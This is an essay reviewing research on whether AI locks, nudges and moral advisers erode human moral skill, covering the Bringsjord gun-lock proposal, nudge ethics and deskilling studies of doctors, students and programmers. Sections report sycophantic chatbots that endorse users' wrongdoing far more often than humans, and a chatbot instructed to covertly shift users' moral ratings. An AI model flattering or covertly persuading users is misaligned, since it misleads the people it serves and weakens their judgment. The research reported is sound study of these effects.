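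*Binding the Self* (2023) proposes that a person's earlier instruction has authority over a later one only if it better expresses the values she still has at the later time. At midnight the woman still cares about not killing anyone, and her decision to have the lock expresses that better than her demand to drive. If she stops drinking for good and, after sober reflection, wants the lock removed, her earlier decision no longer has this authority. So someone who chooses a lock should be able to remove it easily the next afternoon, but not at midnight.

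The law rarely helps people bind themselves against their own later wishes. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1984) gives Schelling's example of a "fat farm", where a person cannot legally commit himself to stay if he later wants to leave. A machine can provide some of this help. A gambler might ask a casino site to lock him out for a year, and because he chose the lock, it would not need to be justified by harm to others or by paternalism.

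For drivers who never chose a lock, the justification still has to come from the cyclist's right to safety.

Binding may also free attention for harder questions. A driver who has already decided not to drive home doesn't have to count her drinks, so she can notice that a friend is unhappy. Some defenders also hope that enforced good conduct becomes a habit. Schelling and Achterhuis support these ideas with examples, but neither measured what people do with the attention they save.

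### A gun that locks itself

The most direct proposal for using AI to prevent harm concerns firearms. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, imagine how the 2019 shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, might have gone if AI had guarded the gunman's rifle. The system has information on the rifle's location in his vehicle and on where and for what purposes he may use it. It has already alerted the police. When he tries to use the rifle in the car park, or even to get it into position, the system locks it. If he then attacks people with a knife, the officers can shoot him, because the AI guarding their guns classifies that as permissible.

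The system would reach these decisions by formal logic:

1. It starts from the principle that killing an innocent person is wrong because it takes away any chance of reaching their future goals.
2. It represents what the gunman wants, what he intends to do and what will happen if nobody stops him.
3. A theorem prover, which is a program that derives conclusions from stated premises, works out whether his act is forbidden.
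4. The program checks for an exception under the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle for judging acts that have both good and bad effects.
5. If the act is forbidden and no exception applies, the gun locks.

The paper's version of the doctrine permits an act only if it is not of a forbidden kind, does enough good overall and is unavoidable. The person must also intend only the good effects, and must not use the bad effects as a means to the good ones. In two simple simulations on a laptop, the program took less than a second to prove that the attacker's gun must lock, and three seconds to prove that a gun aimed at the attacker must not lock.

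The simulations show that a computer can do this reasoning quickly once it has the premises, but getting the premises is harder. The paper says that the system should be able to learn a person's intentions, but it doesn't show how a rifle or a camera would do so. A man taking a rifle out of his truck may be an attacker, or a hunter on his way to a repair shop. The system would need some of the God Machine's insight into people's minds, although it would lock a weapon rather than alter their minds.

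The doctrine also requires a police officer to intend only to save the bystanders, not to kill the attacker. An AI that applied the rule strictly would have to lock the gun of an officer who hated the attacker and wanted him dead, even while the attacker was killing people. The victims' claim supports letting the officer fire, whatever his motive.

Bringsjord and colleagues answer two practical objections. To guard against hackers, they propose building the controls into the hardware. Illegal guns, such as those smuggled into France for the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, are harder to deal with. For these they suggest AI that watches a city through its sensors and stops armed people on their way to an attack. Unlike a lock on a dangerous object, this would put everyone in the city under observation, and the benefit to possible victims would have to outweigh that too.

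The proposal also revives the worry that designers would decide for everyone. The paper says the AI should act ethically even where local laws differ wildly from "standard Occidental ethical theories". There, engineers would overrule the legislature by choosing the AI's ethical theory, as Achterhuis's critics feared.

The paper's last and more modest example is a car that shuts down if its driver is over the alcohol limit. This requires measuring alcohol, not judging anyone's intentions. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that AI could do it "today", but in February 2026 NHTSA still knew of no production car that could measure whether a driver was over the limit without requiring the driver to do anything.

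### Do people accept AI as an enforcer?

People often dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people mind less if an AI only enforces rules that humans have already made. In four experiments, participants read about a company that had put either an AI or a human in charge of keeping its business ethical, then rated how willing they would be to buy from it. In the experiment about a bank, the rating also covered how appropriate they found the enforcer's actions.

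| Participants | Company | Average rating with AI | Average rating with a human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 259 online | Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| 396 students | Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| (same students) | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| 299 online | Bank | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| 601 online | Shoes, no known misconduct | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| (same group) | Shoes, enforcer had put profit before ethics | 3.49 | 3.19 |

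Each participant saw only one version. Participants rated the AI more favorably every time, usually by less than half a point on a scale up to seven. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people suspect humans of ulterior motives. In the bank experiment, participants did suspect the human more, with an average of 4.36 against 3.02 for the AI. But the researchers also predicted that the AI's advantage would disappear if participants were told that the enforcer had a record of putting profit first, and in the fourth experiment, with 601 people, it stayed about the same size.

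The comparison was also favourable to the AI. Participants read that the company paid its executives according to profit, so a human executive enforcing the rules had an obvious reason to cheat. An independent inspector might have done better.

The fifth experiment dropped the executive and asked 302 people directly whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results at a clothing company. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers favoured the AI, the average was 34.47 when the job was to decide the rules and 46.89 when it was only to enforce existing ones. People were more open to an AI enforcing rules than making them, but on average they still slightly favoured a human for enforcement.

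All five experiments measured outsiders' opinions of a company policed by an AI. Shoppers may like the idea of an AI that keeps executives honest but resent one that stops their own car.

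## The case for advising instead of blocking

Some people would try to reduce drunk driving by advising drivers instead of locking their cars. They would use warnings, reminders, well-chosen defaults or an AI adviser, and leave the decision to the driver. This avoids several objections to blocking. A driver who gets advice is still free to do wrong, a freedom John Harris wants to protect, and she still has to decide, as Shannon Vallor wants. But advice works only on people who listen, so it protects other road users less reliably than a lock. And if people follow it without thinking, they may get little practice in moral judgment.

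### What nudges leave open

The best-known version of this approach comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Nudge* (2008), they argue that governments and companies can steer people towards better choices without taking away their freedom. For example, a school cafeteria can put fruit at eye level, and an employer can enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein also count warnings and reminders as nudges, but not taxes or fines, which change what a choice costs. By their definition, a message telling the woman from the dinner that she is over the limit is a nudge, and so is the screen that opens on a taxi booking.

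They think nudges respect freedom because people can ignore them. Like Verbeek, they think some influence is unavoidable. A menu has to list its dishes in some order, as Sunstein (2016) points out in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, and the screen in the woman's car likewise has to open on something. Sunstein often compares nudges to a GPS, which shows drivers how to reach the place they have chosen and lets them go another way without penalty.

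The comparison fits people who already want to do the right thing. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) distinguishes nudges that help people do what they want, for instance by countering weak will or inertia, from nudges that benefit society but may leave the person worse off. The taxi screen helps a driver who cares about cyclists but is tired and tempted, while a driver who doesn't care about them can dismiss it with one tap.

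### Do nudged people learn to choose?

Bovens also asks whether nudges build character. If students take the healthy snack because it comes first in the line, but go back to ice cream as soon as the kitchen changes the display, he says they haven't come to prefer the healthy snack. Ferdman's distinction between habits and skills suggests a similar test for the taxi screen: whether the woman still books a taxi when she has a car without the screen.

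He worries that repeated nudging may leave people less responsible for their own welfare, which he calls "infantilisation". He compares it to a teacher who raises her voice to get attention. This works at first, but she may have to keep getting louder, until fewer children listen than if she had never shouted. Naked Capitalism's *A Note on the Ethics of Nudges* (2016) describes a similar worry as nudges accumulate. A consumer no longer has to think about retirement savings, chocolate bars or pushy salespeople, because someone behind the scenes has dealt with each.

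Bovens admits that the opposite could happen. People might get used to eating well, discover that they like it, or start to see themselves as healthy eaters. He calls this a hard empirical question. If researchers found that heavily nudged populations were less responsible, the irresponsibility might have come first and prompted the nudges.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) object to nudges whether or not nudges have this effect. They think influencing people by anything other than reasons is a way of controlling them. They say that deliberately shaping someone's choice "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if the person would otherwise have chosen just as badly (quoted in Collins, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). They concede that a persuader's smile or air of authority may sway people more than the argument does, but they still see a huge difference in aim and attitude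 between persuading people and shaping their choices. Hausman later added, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, that paternalistic nudges are meant to correct flaws in people's deliberation but rely on the same mechanisms that cause those flaws.

The objection is stronger if nudges depend on people not noticing them. Bovens thinks they typically work better "in the dark". But *Misconceptions about nudges* (Sunstein, 2018) cites experiments in which telling people about a default generally didn't weaken its effect. If that holds for cars, the screen could include a note that it opens on taxis because the driver is over the limit. This would answer the complaint about secrecy and give her a reason to take one. But she might still book the taxi only because it was the easiest thing to do.

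In a 2014 essay in The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to nudges on grounds of dignity, by which he means people's awareness of their own worth as choosers. A pension default takes advantage of an employee's inertia and doesn't teach her to think about retirement. Waldron finds most nudges harmless one by one, but he doubts that he would want to live in a world full of them, and wishes that he "could be made a better chooser."

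Waldron has a similar complaint about some kinds of information, such as warnings about drunk driving. Lawmakers could say that roughly one drunk trip in 10,000 ends in a death. Instead they stress alcohol's share of all traffic deaths, which is more alarming but gives a driver almost no idea of the risk of her own trip. He thinks using such messages disrespects people's ability to reason.

Sunstein replies that calorie labels and risk warnings do educate people, and that busy people exercise their agency when they rely on a sensible default. He also accepts that people should sometimes have to choose for themselves. For example, *Nudge* recommends asking people whether they want to donate their organs when they get a driving licence, instead of assuming an answer.

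Many people seem to agree with him about moral decisions. In a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans that Sunstein discusses, Hagman and colleagues found majority support in both countries for most of the eight nudges they described. But only 42.9 percent of Americans supported making everyone an organ donor unless they opted out. Sunstein's explanation is that people don't want officials to use their inertia against them when a decision is morally sensitive or expensive.

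People can keep all their options and still lose skill at choosing among them. A driver with a GPS can take any road she likes, but *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* reports research linking GPS use to weaker spatial memory.

Waldron assumes that a better chooser would need less outside help. The philosopher Joseph Heath rejects this assumption in *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, on the blog In Due Course. In his book *Enlightenment 2.0* (2014), Heath argues that people have always depended on their surroundings to think well. On this view, a woman who leaves her car keys at home when she goes to a party is using her surroundings intelligently. But she had to think of it herself, whereas the taxi screen does the planning for her.

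### Nudging towards virtue

Some nudges may train judgment. In the conference paper *Policy-Led ‘Ecological’ Virtue-Cultivation*, Niker (2016) starts from Aristotle's view that acting well begins with seeing what matters in a situation. Niker distinguishes "automatic-behavioural" nudges, which only change what people do, from "discernment-developing" nudges, which get people used to noticing morally important details. Niker thinks only the second kind can help cultivate virtue, and makes only modest claims about how much they can do.

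The taxi default looks like an automatic-behavioural nudge, because the woman can accept it without thinking about anyone else. Suppose that at six in the evening the screen instead showed a question about how she planned to get home and whether anyone else at the dinner would need a lift. That might draw her attention to the friend who always drives after drinking. After enough Fridays she might ask him without a prompt, or she might learn to swipe the question away. Niker's argument shows that she could come to ask him unprompted, but not how often this would happen.

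### Boosts

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff's *Nudging and Boosting* (2017) proposes boosts, which are interventions that directly improve people's competence. One example is teaching patients to read medical risks as simple counts ("3 out of 200 women") instead of percentages. Boosts assume that people can learn, whereas nudges work with their weaknesses. Waldron seems to be asking for boosts.

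Bovens (2025) is less convinced. *The ethics of boost* describes a graphic that shows outcomes for 200 women with and without breast cancer screening. Four die of the disease without screening, and three die with screening. But for every woman screening saves, three go through treatment they never needed. Britain's National Health Service declined to publish the graphic, and Bovens wonders whether it feared that women who understood these numbers would turn down screening. The service estimates that screening saves 1,300 lives a year. Bovens suggests that communicators may sometimes have to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

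The problem is worse for drunk driving. If the car told the woman Waldron's figure for a single drunk trip, she would understand the danger better than most drivers do, and she might decide to drive. A woman who declines screening mainly risks her own life, but a drunk driver also endangers people who never saw the figure. Boosts that teach practical skills, such as planning the trip home or refusing a lift without offending anyone, don't have this drawback.

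Boosts are also hard to distinguish from other measures. Hertwig and colleagues count self-nudging as a boost, for example using an app that interrupts mindless scrolling. Bovens asks why it should matter who does the nudging. If a man can increase his capacity by rearranging his own fridge, he can also increase it by asking his wife to rearrange it, and citizens can increase theirs by electing a government that nudges them or makes them wear seat belts.

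By this reasoning, an alcohol lock that voters had chosen would be a boost, because it would improve the community's ability to keep its roads safe. That is different from improving any driver's judgment, which is what critics of moral deskilling worry about.

### Two designs for an AI adviser

Julian Savulescu, who helped invent the God Machine, also proposed a much milder machine with Alberto Giubilini in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018). A user would first tell the software their moral principles and priorities. It would then gather the relevant facts, apply those principles more consistently than a tired or biased human could, and recommend what to do. The user could ignore the recommendation. Giubilini and Savulescu compare the software to the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, an imagined judge who knows all the facts and has no stake in the outcome. Unlike that observer, the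 software would start from the user's own values.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers think this leaves too little for the user to do. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), they propose a program that would question people and help them reason, as Socrates did in Plato's dialogues. The goal would be to make users better at reaching their own judgments.

Suppose a manager at a company that makes child car seats learns that the buckle on one model sometimes opens in a crash. A recall would wipe out the year's profit and his bonus. Only he and one engineer know, and he is tempted to leave the fault out of his next report.

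Suppose an employee knows of a fault in the children's seats his company sells. He has told Giubilini and Savulescu's AI adviser that his priorities are children's safety first, honesty second and his colleagues' jobs third. The software looks up the test results, the number of seats sold and the law on reporting defects. It advises him to report the fault today, because hiding it would sacrifice his first two priorities to his third. This could help a man who has convinced himself that he is keeping quiet for his colleagues' sake. But if he had ranked loyalty to the company first, the same software might advise him to wait. Even when the advice is good, he doesn't have to work out the answer himself.

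Lara and Deckers's assistant would give him several kinds of help, mostly by asking questions such as these:

- What do the crash tests show, and how many families own the seat?
- He calls the fault "minor". What would a serious fault be?
- He says the seat must be safe because no child has been hurt. Does that follow if it has been on sale for only two months?
- Would he accept the same silence from a company that had sold a seat to him?
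- How much is his bonus affecting his view?
- If he decides to report the fault, whom should he tell first, and how?

He has to answer these questions himself, so he gets practice in noticing what matters and judging it. But the conversation takes longer, he can break it off, and he may talk himself into keeping quiet while parents go on buying the seat. Neither adviser could stop him from keeping quiet, whereas a testing system that sent every failed result straight to the regulator would protect the children whatever he decided. Both proposals exist only as designs, and neither paper tests whether users' judgment would improve.

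### Advice in place of judgment

The main objection to advising is that people may simply do what the adviser recommends. Advice could then deskill them as much as a block does, and across far more decisions, because people can ask a chatbot about anything, while an alcohol lock only prevents drunk driving.

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that the design of current chatbots encourages this. A search engine lists sources for people to compare, but a chatbot usually gives one fluent answer and leaves out the alternatives. Users may not think to challenge the answer because the conversation feels cooperative, and references can make it seem that someone has already checked it. Different chatbots may also give similar answers. The paper cites a study in which models from several companies, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of two answers.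 Managers who consulted different chatbots about a faulty product might therefore all get the same advice, with the same omissions.

The case for advising instead of blocking is an argument about design, not a measurement of moral skill. Of the 584 empirical papers in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, only 21 were about AI, and most of those relied on self-reports. There is better evidence that chatbot advice changes people's moral judgments, at least in the short run.

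### How far chatbots shift moral judgments

In an early experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge a case of this kind. The advice influenced their judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 percent said they would have judged the same way without it.

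This suggests that advice could be worse for moral skill than a block in one way. A driver whose car won't start knows the lock stopped them, but someone who has adopted a chatbot's opinion may think it was their own all along, and so see no need to practise.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether such changes last. They asked 53 people, with an average age of 23, to rate the immorality of acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. Forty-seven of the participants came back about two weeks later.

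| What the chatbot did | Rating before | Right after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Discussed non-moral topics (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shift towards strictness was more than a point, and the shift towards leniency about half a point. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed less consistently.

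The persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which weakens the design because extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate something again. The comparison cases started near the middle, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

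Even if the effect is entirely real, it came from a chatbot instructed to persuade. The experiment is little evidence about a chatbot that questions people without trying to steer them. It does show why the difference matters, since users might not be able to tell which kind they are talking to.

### Flattering chatbots

Commercial chatbots may have a different bias, towards approving of whatever the user has already done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every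 case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them.

The Decoder recounts an example in which someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025, according to their 2025 preprint, so newer models may flatter people more or less than these did.

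Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. The first experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives.

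Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, making things better or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered group scored on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
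| Imagined dispute, varied source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, but flattery still reduced willingness to repair by about 10 percent. A warmer tone made no significant difference to either rating. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one. Flattering replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain these effects. If so, flattering replies weaken people's ability to notice what matters in a situation, which is the part of moral skill that Niker hopes nudges can train.

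But the experiments don't show that flattery left people worse off than no advice would have. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. In the live chats, they told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Criticism may therefore account for some of the gap by making people more willing to apologise. This gives defenders of advising little encouragement, because the critical chatbot blamed people whether or not they had done anything wrong. Someone who apologises because a chatbot told them to hasn't necessarily judged the conflict any better than someone who refuses because a chatbot told them to.

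All three experiments also measured people's views right after a single exchange, so they can't show whether months of flattery would weaken people's ability to judge a conflict on their own.

Across the experiments, people rated flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than critical ones. In two of the experiments, they also said they were 13 percent more likely to use the flattering chatbot again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues infer that companies have little commercial reason to make their chatbots less agreeable. A company that sold a Socratic assistant might lose customers to one whose chatbot praised them. The manager with the faulty buckle could also close the assistant when its questions became uncomfortable and ask other chatbots until one agreed with him, but this would not get him around an automatic report to the regulator.

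## Do skills fade when machines do the judging?

Vallor argues that moral skill needs practice, which implies that people who let machines judge for them will get worse at judging. Others, such as Hovd, think ordinary life already gives people most of the moral skill they need. Evidence could in principle show who is right. Researchers have taken AI away from doctors, programmers and people doing sums and measured how well they managed without it, but they have hardly studied moral skill in this way.

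### Looking for polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors did without the AI, 795 from the three months or so before it was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors did all of them, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

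This is a before-and-after comparison, not a trial, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Workload is one possible cause. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The patients also changed a little. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference. Detection fell most at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, which chance alone would tend to produce.

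Another result makes it harder to blame AI alone. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients even with the AI on, no better than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had got worse. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination didn't change.

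A Norwegian study found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
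| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse in the last phase than in the first. This study also has weaknesses, since it had no comparison group and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' figures are still compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

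Both results may be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the lost skill may return once doctors stop using the AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

### Doing sums after AI

Randomised trials are better at showing cause. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans for three trials and analysed the results of 1,058. In the first two, people worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had the solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and get the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three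 more problems unaided. The third trial used reading questions. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, no-AI group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no-AI group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
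| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure that everyone left could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass by copying answers, so that group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. The second experiment tested everyone before the AI appeared, which makes its estimate for fractions more reliable. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment, or 0.20 of a standard deviation, down from 0.45. The difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

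How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups did about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which pupils who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse once it was taken away, though a version designed as a tutor partly prevented this.

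The session took about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately after participants lost access to the AI. The trials therefore can't show whether the effect would last until the next day or grow over years of use.

### Learning to program with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a code library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, about 15 percent of the marks (the paper gives 17 percent), and had not completed the tasks significantly faster.

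The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, so they had practised this skill with immediate feedback. Within the AI group, the four people who let the assistant write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent, roughly the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny, and here too people chose how to use the assistant.

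Coding agents, a newer kind of tool, take over even more of the work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly, and others with a chatbot that offered only short, general snippets. The agent group built better pages but understood their own code much less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When they had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group despite starting from better code, yet they still preferred the agent.

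The students had produced good work that they couldn't explain, which falls short of skill as Julia Annas describes it. A manager who reports a safety fault only because an AI adviser told him to may be in the same position.

### Disuse, missed learning and effort

Vallor worries that experienced adults' skills will fade from lack of use. The studies of doctors and fractions support that worry less than they seem to.

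The AI group can't have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes, but they had practised less just before the test, and some had apparently become less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels like more effort after a run of instant answers. The Polish doctors had also kept practising without AI, doing 648 such examinations in the later period, compared with 795 earlier. If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, the more likely explanation is the one Budzyń and colleagues propose, that people who get used to such support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That would also explain why the Norwegian doctors showed no loss after giving up AI altogether.

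The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment failed to learn a skill, rather than losing one they already had. This is the best-supported of the effects, although the experiment was small and lasted about an hour.

Airline pilots offer better evidence about disuse, because many have flown mostly on autopilot for years. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying was somewhat rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep these mental skills if they stay actively engaged while the automation flies. The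 sample was small, but the result suggests judgment may fade sooner than physical technique.

If the alcohol lock only makes the woman from the dinner pay less attention to how much she drinks, she may recover soon after she starts driving a car without one. She will need practice to recover the skill if she loses it through disuse. Shen and Tamkin's result is more relevant to her son, who hasn't learned the skill yet.

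### Is moral skill like these skills?

The comparison is most convincing for noticing. A doctor searching for polyps has to spot a small irregularity that nobody has pointed out, and a good friend does something similar when she notices that a cheerful guest is close to tears. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was also looking for polyps. People might likewise pay less attention to cruelty in a group chat if they assume a filter will catch it. Judging and acting well also seem to improve with repetition and feedback, as debugging does. Someone who has apologised badly a few times and seen how the other person reacted will probably do it better next time.

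People practise morality all day, so AI that makes some judgments for them may not leave them short of practice. This objection also applies to Vallor's comparison with factory work. But it is less reassuring if skills fade because people make less effort. The Polish doctors also had plenty of practice without AI, and it may not have protected their skills.

Another difficulty is that moral judgments often get no clear feedback. A laboratory can confirm that a polyp was an adenoma, and a programmer can see whether code runs, but two thoughtful people may disagree for years about whether a man was right to put his mother in a care home. This makes moral skill harder to learn from experience than programming, which weakens the claim that losing some of that experience does much harm. Some moral feedback is clearer, though. Someone who meant to tease a friend and made him cry has plainly made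 a mistake.

A deeper objection is that caring about people isn't a technique. Aristotle points out that a deliberate mistake reflects better on someone's skill in a craft than an accidental one, but worse on their practical wisdom. A doctor who deliberately ignores a polyp may still be an excellent endoscopist, but a man who sees that his friend is in distress and deliberately ignores it lacks practical wisdom, however perceptive he is. So a person's results on tests of moral skill, however good or bad, don't establish whether they still care about people. The skipped problems in Liu and colleagues' trials are slightly closer to this kind of loss because they reflect people's willingness to try, but giving up on a fraction problem is very different from abandoning a friend.

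### Doing a task and stopping an act

All these experiments also concern machines that do part of a task for someone, such as software that marks polyps for a doctor. A machine that blocks a harmful act doesn't help the person carry it out, and may leave them with more to work out.

The evidence applies best when a block also replaces a judgment the person would otherwise make. An alcohol lock, for example, tests whether the driver is over the limit. If she stops estimating this herself, she is relying on the lock much as a doctor might rely on the marks on the screen. These studies give no reason to expect her to get worse at the judgments she still makes herself.

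These experiments give even less reason to worry about a chatbot that refuses a request. Liu and colleagues complain that AI systems almost never refuse to help except for safety reasons, whereas a good mentor sometimes holds back so that the student learns. If a chatbot refuses to write a cruel message, the person who asked has to write it without help or think again. The refusal might weaken moral judgment if people came to treat whatever the chatbot allowed as acceptable, but none of the experiments tested that.

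### What researchers have measured

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* covers mostly conceptual work on moral deskilling. The closest it comes to a measurement is a single classroom study, which found a modest link between AI use and students' development. The review included only work on harms and didn't assess the quality of the studies, so it can't show whether technology does moral skill more harm than good. It also warns against assuming the worst, since broad reviews of the evidence have often found only trivial effects on mental performance, despite earlier predictions that screens would cause "digital dementia".

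In September 2026 the press reported on a theoretical paper that predicts a loss of moral insight among managers but does not measure one. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that managers who overuse generative AI may become less able to build moral insights. The University of Bath, which led the work, announced that managers could suffer "epistemic de-skilling", a gradual loss of abilities connected with knowledge. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* that the paper sets out a model. It was published in the *Academy of Management Review*, a journal for theory.

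The model is still useful because it predicts when AI will weaken judgment. It predicts that managers who use AI as a shortcut under time pressure will gradually lose judgment. Those who have to explain and defend their decisions may gain some, for example by using AI to challenge their assumptions. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of managers the same AI and asking only one group to justify their decisions to colleagues.

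Experiments on moral advice mostly measure how the advice influences people's judgments. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity (2026)* found that the reasons an AI gives can shape people's moral judgments. Chatbot experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues had similar results. But a change of opinion doesn't show that someone has lost moral skill, and in some cases the new opinion may be better.

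Asking people about their abilities can't replace testing those abilities. In a survey by the software company GoTo, reported by HR Dive, 46 percent of Generation Z workers said that relying on AI had made them less intelligent. But the scoping review cites several studies in which AI users overestimated their own competence.

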